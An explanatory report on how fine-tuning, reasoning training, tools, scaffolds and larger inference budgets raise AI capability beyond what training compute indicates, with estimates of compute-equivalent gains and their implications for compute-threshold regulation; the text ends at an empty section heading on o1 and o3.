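# How post-training methods and inference compute raise AI capability beyond what training compute indicates

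## What training compute indicates, and what can change after training

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to set an AI model's parameters. The parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, governments treat training compute as an early sign of what a model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties based on it, and at least one draft treaty would impose a prohibition. But capability can keep rising after the main training run ends. Developers can train a model further, connect it to tools or let it reason for longer, often at a small fraction of the main run's cost, and training compute then accounts for less of what the model can do.

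### How developers build and run a model

Training begins with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training is any later training that changes the parameters. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning is the main technique behind reasoning models, which write out a long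 chain of reasoning before they answer.

In deployment, the developer or another company builds the trained model into a product that people use. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation this takes is called inference compute. Inference does not change the model's parameters. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but the total across all users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

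Published figures for training compute often cover less than the definition above. The same article notes that they usually include only the final pre-training run and omit test runs and everything after pre-training. The EU AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for the narrow count. They pointed out that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute alone. They also noted that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Their third reason was that downstream developers fine-tune models so often that measuring every version again would be a heavy burden. Their percentages predate reasoning models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning, so anyone comparing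 two figures today has to check which stages each one includes.

### Why the figure became the usual early indicator

The case for using training compute to estimate capability starts with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have measured between the compute used in a training run and the model's loss, or the size of its prediction errors. More compute, with data and parameters to match, lowers the loss, and a lower loss tends to go with better results on practical tests. A developer can also calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before the run starts, when there is no model to test yet.

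A large training run is also hard to hide. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The Institute for Law & AI's article implies that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take 10,000 A100s more than ten weeks at their rated speed, and real runs are slower. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that a few companies dominate the key steps of chip production, and that governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data, algorithms or finished models.

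Even so, training compute has always been a rough indicator. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Capabilities can also appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, which according to the Institute for Law & AI's article is equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. Those improvements affect each new generation of models, whereas gains made after training can raise the capability of a model whose compute figure a regulator already has on file.

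The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 AI improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* dates the change to late 2024, when, in his account, the growth of pre-training had stalled and reinforcement learning took over. GPT-5 is the clearest example. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on scaling up post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger amounts of training compute once it had learned to scale post-training productively.

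### Three uses of the figure

How much harm the later gains do depends on what someone wants from the number.

Regulators mostly use training compute as a filter. Models above a threshold get closer scrutiny, such as capability tests and risk assessments, and the rest are left alone. Heim and Koessler defend only this use. They argue that a crude measure is good enough to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but that the precautions a developer must take should depend on the results of that scrutiny. Gains after training weaken this filter mainly below the threshold, where a modest model can become a strong one without anyone having examined it. The problem is smaller above the threshold because evaluators can apply fine-tuning and other improvements before they test, though they can still miss improvements invented later.

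A cap forbids training above a certain amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with such a cap. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence. The drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so they used computation as "an available proxy". Later improvements in permitted models are a bigger problem for a cap than for a filter, because a cap is meant to hold capability down and can fail to do so even if every party complies. The drafters partly anticipated this problem. They counted between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded their proposed limit in mid-2025,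 many with openly released weights (the files that contain the parameters), and judged it infeasible to stop people from using them. They therefore added a separate, lower limit on post-training and restrictions on research into better algorithms. The article that limits training does not restrict how long a permitted model may reason about a task.

The third use is forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes extrapolation of training compute, which has grown roughly four to six times a year since 2010, as an established method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how such a forecast works. They start from the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that an AI agent completes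 half the time. Their model is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. A second equation makes progress in A depend on the compute that developers spend on experiments. Since the horizon and total research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Fed with OpenAI's own spending projections, it puts the arrival of agents that can do month-long tasks half the time at 2033, where the simple trend gives 2029.

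The paper tested one implication of the model within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that a single slope between log compute and log horizon fitted well, with some levelling off at the top. It does not treat two families as decisive. The more important limitation here is that neither the model nor the compute data includes inference compute, and post-training improvements can enter the model only through A. If developers gain more from either than they did in the years used for the fit, the capability will arrive earlier than forecast, with no sign of it in the training-compute data.

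### Four routes to higher capability after pre-training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "post-training enhancement" for techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It sorts them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. For governance, it is more useful to divide them by what changes and who can change it, which gives four routes to greater capability.

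**Further training** is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning applied to the pre-trained model, and it changes the model's parameters. The developer can do it, and so can anyone who has the weights or buys fine-tuning as a service from the developer. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

**Tools and scaffolds** let a model act. A scaffold is software around the model that supplies a memory, a loop of repeated steps and tools such as a web browser. Developers, customers and holders of the weights can all add one without changing the model's parameters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore treats the builder of scaffolds as a separate party from the developer who trains the model, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it. A rule that binds only the developer leaves the other three free to add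 capability.

**Larger inference budgets** let a model spend more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), FLOP or money on one task, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts from which the user or a program picks the best. The parameters stay the same, so one set of weights has different levels of performance at different budgets. Anyone who can run the model and pay for the extra computation can increase the budget, though customers have to work within the developer's limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that evaluators should report capability as a function of inference compute, since a single score at one budget can hide what a model achieves at a larger one. Many methods reach a plateau, beyond which extra computation adds nothing.

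**Generated training data** is output from one model that is used to train its successor. This changes only the successor's parameters. Mainly developers use this method, but so can anyone who holds the weights or can collect enough of a model's answers. The familiar form is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model or one run with more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who obtained highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distilling a stronger model spreads capability to more people but does not by itself advance the frontier.

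In practice the routes overlap. For instance, reinforcement learning trains a model to use a long chain of reasoning productively, which makes larger inference budgets worthwhile. Ord holds that this is its main benefit. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

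Capability gains after training leave open how much warning a training-compute figure still gives of what a model can do, and whether governments must also track the compute used in deployment. Ansari reviewed the training-compute thresholds of the EU and the United States and the emerging British rules, and found that none places an obligation on inference. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes limits on both the total computation used in training and the rate of computation in use.

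### Inference in deployment and inference during training

What training compute indicates and what can change after training both depend on where developers spend the extra inference compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference during deployment, which improves the answer to the current task, from inference during training, which improves the next set of parameters.

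His accounting of a model's lifetime compute makes the difference concrete. Leaving out constant factors, it is

C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the pre-training data, P the compute for post-training, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens per answer. (C here is the lifetime total, not training compute alone.) For a model of about GPT-4's level Ord uses rough values of 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 10³ tokens per answer. Pre-training then takes 10²⁵ FLOP and one answer 10¹⁵. Suppose a user lets the model spend 10,000 times as many tokens on a hard problem. That answer takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the pre-training run and about nine hours' work for a single A100 at its rated speed. Ten billion answers of that length would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 training runs. A large inference budget is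 therefore within many people's reach for a few tasks, and only the owners of very large stocks of chips could offer it to everyone.

Training-compute figures do not include the compute used for inference in deployment. Each use requires that compute again, which slows the spread of the capability. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times the inference compute to reach some level, a given stock of chips can apply it to only 1% as many tasks. Inference is also easy to divide among data centres, so having the largest sites becomes a less reliable sign of having the most capable systems.

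Inference during training can have a more lasting benefit. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead, which gave much stronger play but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the choices that the network and search made together, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the full system had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had stored part of the gains from search in the network's parameters, so the program could use them without extra computation per move.

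Language models may or may not be able to improve in the same way. Most tasks lack the clear win or loss that ends a game of Go, and Ord lists several reasons why the process might stall early. If it does work, a training-compute figure can still include the compute this process uses, provided that the definition covers generating data and the developer reports it. The greater danger is that a company could make its internal models much more capable before anyone outside knew.

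Ord has since softened his conclusion about deployment. In February 2025 he wrote that a rapid shift to scaling inference at deployment would derail governance by training-compute thresholds. In the version revised that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says the shift would "potentially undermine" them. He expects developers to scale inference in deployment and in training at the same time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* applies both halves of this distinction to a cap on training. The same hardware can serve either use. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a laboratory whose customer service, capability research and safety research all draw on one stock of chips. Chips used to generate answers for customers can later generate training data for the next model, which makes it hard for an inspector to tell the two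 uses apart.

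## Measuring what tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add to a trained model

A regulator who knows a model's training compute still has to estimate how much later enhancements have added to its capability. The most convenient unit for that estimate is training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement in performance. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP receives an enhancement with a gain of 5, it performs as well on the task in question as an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

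Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to post-training enhancements in December 2023. The papers introducing these techniques reported results on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on a knowledge quiz. Converting the gains into equivalent amounts of training compute makes them roughly comparable.

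### From a test score to a compute-equivalent gain

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Test several plain models from one family, trained with different amounts of compute, and fit a curve P = f(C) that gives performance P for training compute C.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with compute C and record its score, P*.
3. Read off the curve the compute C′ at which a plain model would also score P*.
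4. Divide C′ by C.

In one line, the gain is f⁻¹(P*) / C. If scores rise by a steady b points for each order of magnitude of training compute, and the enhancement adds ΔP points, this simplifies to

gain = 10^(ΔP / b)

Suppose plain models improve by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and giving one of them a calculator adds 7 points. The calculator is then equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. This result depends heavily on how fast plain models improve with compute. If they improved by only 2 points per tenfold increase, the same 7 points would be equivalent to a factor of 10^3.5, or more than 3,000.

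Published results seldom include enough models to fit a good curve, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. For most techniques, they looked for a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain from the technique. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

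Where the data allowed it, they instead used the slope of scores against pre-training compute. One technique improved a "verifier", a model that judges solutions to mathematics problems, by having people mark each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. This raised the score by about 8 points. In the same paper, a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 20 points higher without the technique. The technique was therefore equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

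### The estimates from 2023

The table gives one or two results for each of the five types of enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

| Enhancement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
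| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | Prompting | More than 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that explores and tests alternative actions | Scaffolding | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on science and engineering; more than 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
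| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human examples and ratings | Data | More than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues summarised the survey by saying that some enhancements offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That figure covers only the one-time compute for fine-tuning. It excludes labour and the extra computation for every answer, which for the verifier was 200 times the original amount. Marking the reasoning steps for the improved verifier took about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, but it also took 800,000 human labels, which at five seconds each is more than 1,000 hours of work. The one-time compute is still the relevant figure for someone who wants to show that a model can do a dangerous task once, because running a model a few times takes little compute by comparison.

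The chain-of-thought estimate is the least reliable in the table, as the survey's appendix shows. The figure of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without the enhancement, so the comparison overstated the gain from chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of the difference arises because the second set of tasks contained less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

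### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which combine further training with longer answers, appeared after that survey. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same measure to them. It fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near zero and near full marks, to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It then paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably based on. The main pair was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-4o. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 at its high setting scored as well as the curve predicted for an ordinary model with about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute.

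Epoch AI repeated the exercise on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and a mock AIME exam, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Its estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thought it most likely that reasoning training had added less than 20% to the compute of the models it examined, so a training-compute figure would reflect almost none of this gain.

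Because users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended reasoning, Epoch AI could also use the Claude pair to estimate roughly how much of the gain came from additional training and how much from longer reasoning. It found that the two contributed about equally. Since gains multiply, a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3 from each. However, even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training came from a larger inference budget.

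These estimates depend on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on. OpenAI may have built o3, the successor to o1, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and the Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The fitted curve also attributes all of the improvement across GPT models to compute, although newer models had better algorithms too. It therefore overstates the benefit of extra training compute, so the gain from reasoning may be larger than estimated. The data support estimates only to within about an order of magnitude.

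The gains from reasoning are fairly broad. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks over-represent tasks with answers that a program can check, which are also the easiest tasks to train reasoning models on, so the share of real work that benefits could be smaller.

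A controlled experiment would remove much of the guesswork. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one for pre-training improvements. The researchers trained a small model of about 165 million parameters, modelled on GPT-2, with and without each improvement, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the compute multipliers that leading companies regularly find. He puts small ones at about 1.2, medium ones at about 2 and the rare very large ones at about 10. Reasoning training would fall in the top group.

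Researchers have done much less of this kind of measurement for post-training. In a 2026 essay on software progress, Epoch AI noted that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training improvements because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it. The main yearly rate it could find was a threefold improvement, from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called that an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

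### How much a scaffold changes the score

The largest recent effect of a scaffold was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs compared with human players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, reports results for OpenAI's newest flagship model under two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Those scores used different reasoning-effort settings, but Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter harness at every setting.

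| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

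The harnesses differ in what they keep between turns of a game. The software sends Astra a new request for each turn. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had already tested the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about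 a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

Whether the adapter adds capability or stops the harness from suppressing it depends on what counts as the plain model. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and sells them that way, so from its point of view the Standard harness removes part of the product. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fair. A regulator who wants to know what users can do with Astra needs the higher score, but one tracking progress between models has to hold the harness constant. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how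 news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run code. Astra used this general tool to build specialised ones for each game, such as programs that read the board and search for a path. In one maze game, it first wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting guards' movements.

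Results on other benchmarks are mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several large gaps between scaffolds from HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%. Gaps this large can be much bigger than the differences between models. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, the scores of six leading models using the same scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other.

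*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found almost the opposite in a more controlled test. It ran each of three recent open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold offered a single command-line tool and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files and had no such limit. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the task 32%. If about half the runs succeeded, those shares would mean typical differences of about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. The scaffold had more effect on token use, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

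One explanation is that newer models depend less on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a 2026 paper on general assistant tasks, treats this as a hypothesis to test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, provides some support with published results for the same models under different scaffolds. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only from 73.2% to 77.6%. With a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, Opus 4.5 came within a point of its score with a far more elaborate one. Developers may also be reducing the dependence through training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, attributes steady results across several scaffolds to the variety of tools and formats in the training data.

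But Astra is newer than any of these Claude models, and its gap on ARC-AGI-3 is larger than theirs. The type of task probably matters more than the model's age. In a programming task, the files preserve most of the work, so an agent that forgets its earlier reasoning can reread the code, whereas in an unfamiliar game, what the agent has learned exists only in its memory. Scores seem to differ little among scaffolds that provide what a task requires, but a scaffold that withholds something essential can cut a strong model's score by a third or more.

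Average scores can also hide changes in what a model can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across different scaffolds. The agreement score was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the second estimate is very uncertain. The paper also estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold affects which tasks succeed more than changing the model does. A model can therefore get the same average score with two scaffolds but solve a task with one that it fails with the other. Evaluators concerned about a few dangerous tasks have to check the results for each task and try several scaffolds, including the one the developer uses in its own products.

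### Where the measure fails

A compute-equivalent gain measures a technique's effect on one task, so no single gain describes the technique as a whole. Toolformer's access to a translator did not significantly improve its translation, and InstructGPT's very large gain was in following instructions, which OpenAI had trained it to do. General training usually improves a model at many tasks at once, so a model with a gain of 20 on one benchmark is rarely equivalent overall to a model with 20 times the training compute.

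The measure fails where more plain training would not reach the enhanced score. The calculation still produces a number, but it mostly reflects how flat the curve of score against compute is. For the model fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line of score against log compute and estimated a gain of 5 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1,700 on the harder MATH benchmark. When the model also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million. They judged some of these results implausibly high.

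Their calculation underestimated the benefit of chain of thought on a test called AQuA. Without chain of thought, the larger model happened to score worse than the smaller one, so the curve sloped downwards and the formula returned 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. Chain of thought had actually raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

Agent scaffolds often have no valid baseline, because a model without tools cannot browse the web or run a chemistry robot, however much compute went into its training. For such cases, Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing two scaffolds on the same agent benchmark, with the simpler one as the baseline. The same method could convert Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 into an equivalent increase in training compute, but it would require Standard-harness scores from a series of similar models trained with different amounts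 of compute, and ARC Prize's comparison covers only Astra. A score of 99.9% is also hard to convert, because near 100% a tiny change in the score corresponds to a huge change in the estimated compute.

The gain can also change with model size. Chain of thought and Toolformer both helped larger models more than small ones. In an example from pre-training given by Epoch AI, the transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of neural network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An estimate from a small model may therefore be far too low for a frontier model. For scaffolds, the estimate could instead be too high if newer models depend on them less.

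Davidson and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems but defended using the measure in aggregate. They argued that experiments can identify the worst cases and that many noisy estimates together still indicate that cheap techniques can match the gain from one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. This defence works for random errors but is weaker against selection bias, because researchers tend to publish results on the tasks where their technique does best, and averaging those results doesn't remove the bias. The range of 5 to 20 is best read as the gain from a good technique on a task that suited it.

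### Combining several enhancements

Real products combine many enhancements, and a regulator would like to know the total gain. Multiplying the individual gains assumes that each technique helps as much on an enhanced model as on a plain one. This assumption fails when two techniques correct the same mistakes, because the second has fewer left to correct. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but found few studies that reported results both for single enhancements and for the combination.

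Lifland, Becker and Campos made the most explicit attempt to estimate a total gain in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary 2024 write-up for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They wanted to know how much more capable a model becomes in the years after someone publishes or steals its weights. They first adjusted each published gain to a hypothetical "average task". For example, WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on question answering. They judged that it helped on about two-fifths of the relevant kinds of task, so they lowered its gain to 8.

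They then combined similar techniques by raising each additional gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they called its composability. A value of 1 means full multiplication, and 0 means that the technique adds nothing to those already in place. For tools, they started with WebGPT's 8. A method for retrieving stored text had a gain of 2 but largely duplicated WebGPT, so they gave it an exponent of 0.2. Toolformer had a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3. The total is

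8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

where plain multiplication would give 112.

To combine the five types of enhancement, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

Here C₀ is the largest of the five totals, C₄ is the smallest, and M is a constant that Lifland and colleagues set at 0.6. By October 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into a gain of about 45,000, while simply multiplying the five totals gives almost 900 million. Setting M at 0.3 would reduce the gain to about 1,200, so the choice of this one constant, which they call arbitrary, can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

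There is too little evidence to settle what the constant should be. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make an earlier agent method, ReAct, redundant. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, they estimated gains of about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,800 for the two together, which is slightly more than the product of the separate gains. But the estimate for LATS came from a line through only two data points, so this result is weak evidence that the gains multiply fully.

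AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, shows more directly how the effects of techniques accumulate. According to results that Davidson and colleagues reproduce, DeepMind added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and then went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Two techniques supplied most of the improvement, and three were followed by a slightly lower score. Each technique's contribution might have been different if DeepMind had added them in another order, so even this series does not measure what each is worth alone.

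Lifland and colleagues concluded that the existing data were not enough for a forecast. They called for experiments on how enhancements combine, and for direct tests on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities rather than on an average task. An evaluator with access to the model can avoid the formula by applying the best available combination of enhancements and measuring the result, which Davidson and colleagues also recommend. They add that this result is a lower bound, because someone may find a better combination after the test.

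## Estimating what a larger inference budget adds

A developer who fine-tunes a model or gives it a tool can measure the gain after making the change. An inference budget has no natural end point, because a user can always pay for ten times as many tokens. Estimating what a larger budget adds therefore requires two numbers. The first is the exchange rate, which is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace at equal performance. The second is the plateau, the point at which more inference compute stops helping. Researchers roughly agree on the exchange rate but disagree about the plateau, which usually affects the estimate more.

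### How extra computation improves an answer

A model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOP for each token it writes, so its inference compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The simplest way to use more tokens is to write a longer chain of reasoning. The model reads its earlier steps before writing the next one, so it can split a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try another method. An agent with tools can also run a program, read the error message and correct the code. If the budget runs out too early, the evaluator records a failure on a task the agent might have solved.

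Repeated sampling means giving the same model the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a programming problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of writing at least one correct program in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. But the extra attempts help only if the user can pick out a correct program. Automatic tests can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Without such a check, a user who picks one of the 500 answers at random still has only a 1% chance of getting a correct one.

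A weak check helps only up to a point. Suppose a test accepts every correct program and also 1% of the incorrect ones. If a model is right 1% of the time, correct and incorrect programs pass in almost equal numbers, so the first program to pass is right about half the time, and drawing more samples does not raise that rate. Taking a vote among the samples needs no check, but it works only if the right answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the right number on 40% of attempts, and no wrong number on more than 10%, a large vote will almost always pick the right number. If it gives the right number on 1% of attempts and the same wrong number on 30%, adding votes makes the wrong number more likely to win.

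In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), parallel attempts made it more likely that at least one was right, but the practical gain was limited because the agents had difficulty choosing the right one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a program scores candidate answers. In this model, drawing more candidates beats additional training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

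Search checks partial solutions. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero used, explores possible continuations, scores them and devotes most of the remaining budget to the promising ones. Tree of Thoughts applies a similar search to a language model's reasoning steps. Search can waste less computation than making complete, independent attempts, but it requires a reasonable way to judge unfinished solutions.

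A formula in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows why a plateau might exist even with good methods. It extends an ordinary scaling law for the model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples, and the other letters are constants. More samples reduce only the last term. Once that term is close to zero, only a larger model or more training data can reduce the loss further. The formula also implies that two models with equal training compute can gain different amounts from the same inference budget. A model half the size can generate twice as many samples with the same compute, so the paper recommends training smaller models on much more data than the usual scaling laws suggest.

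### The results for o1 and o3

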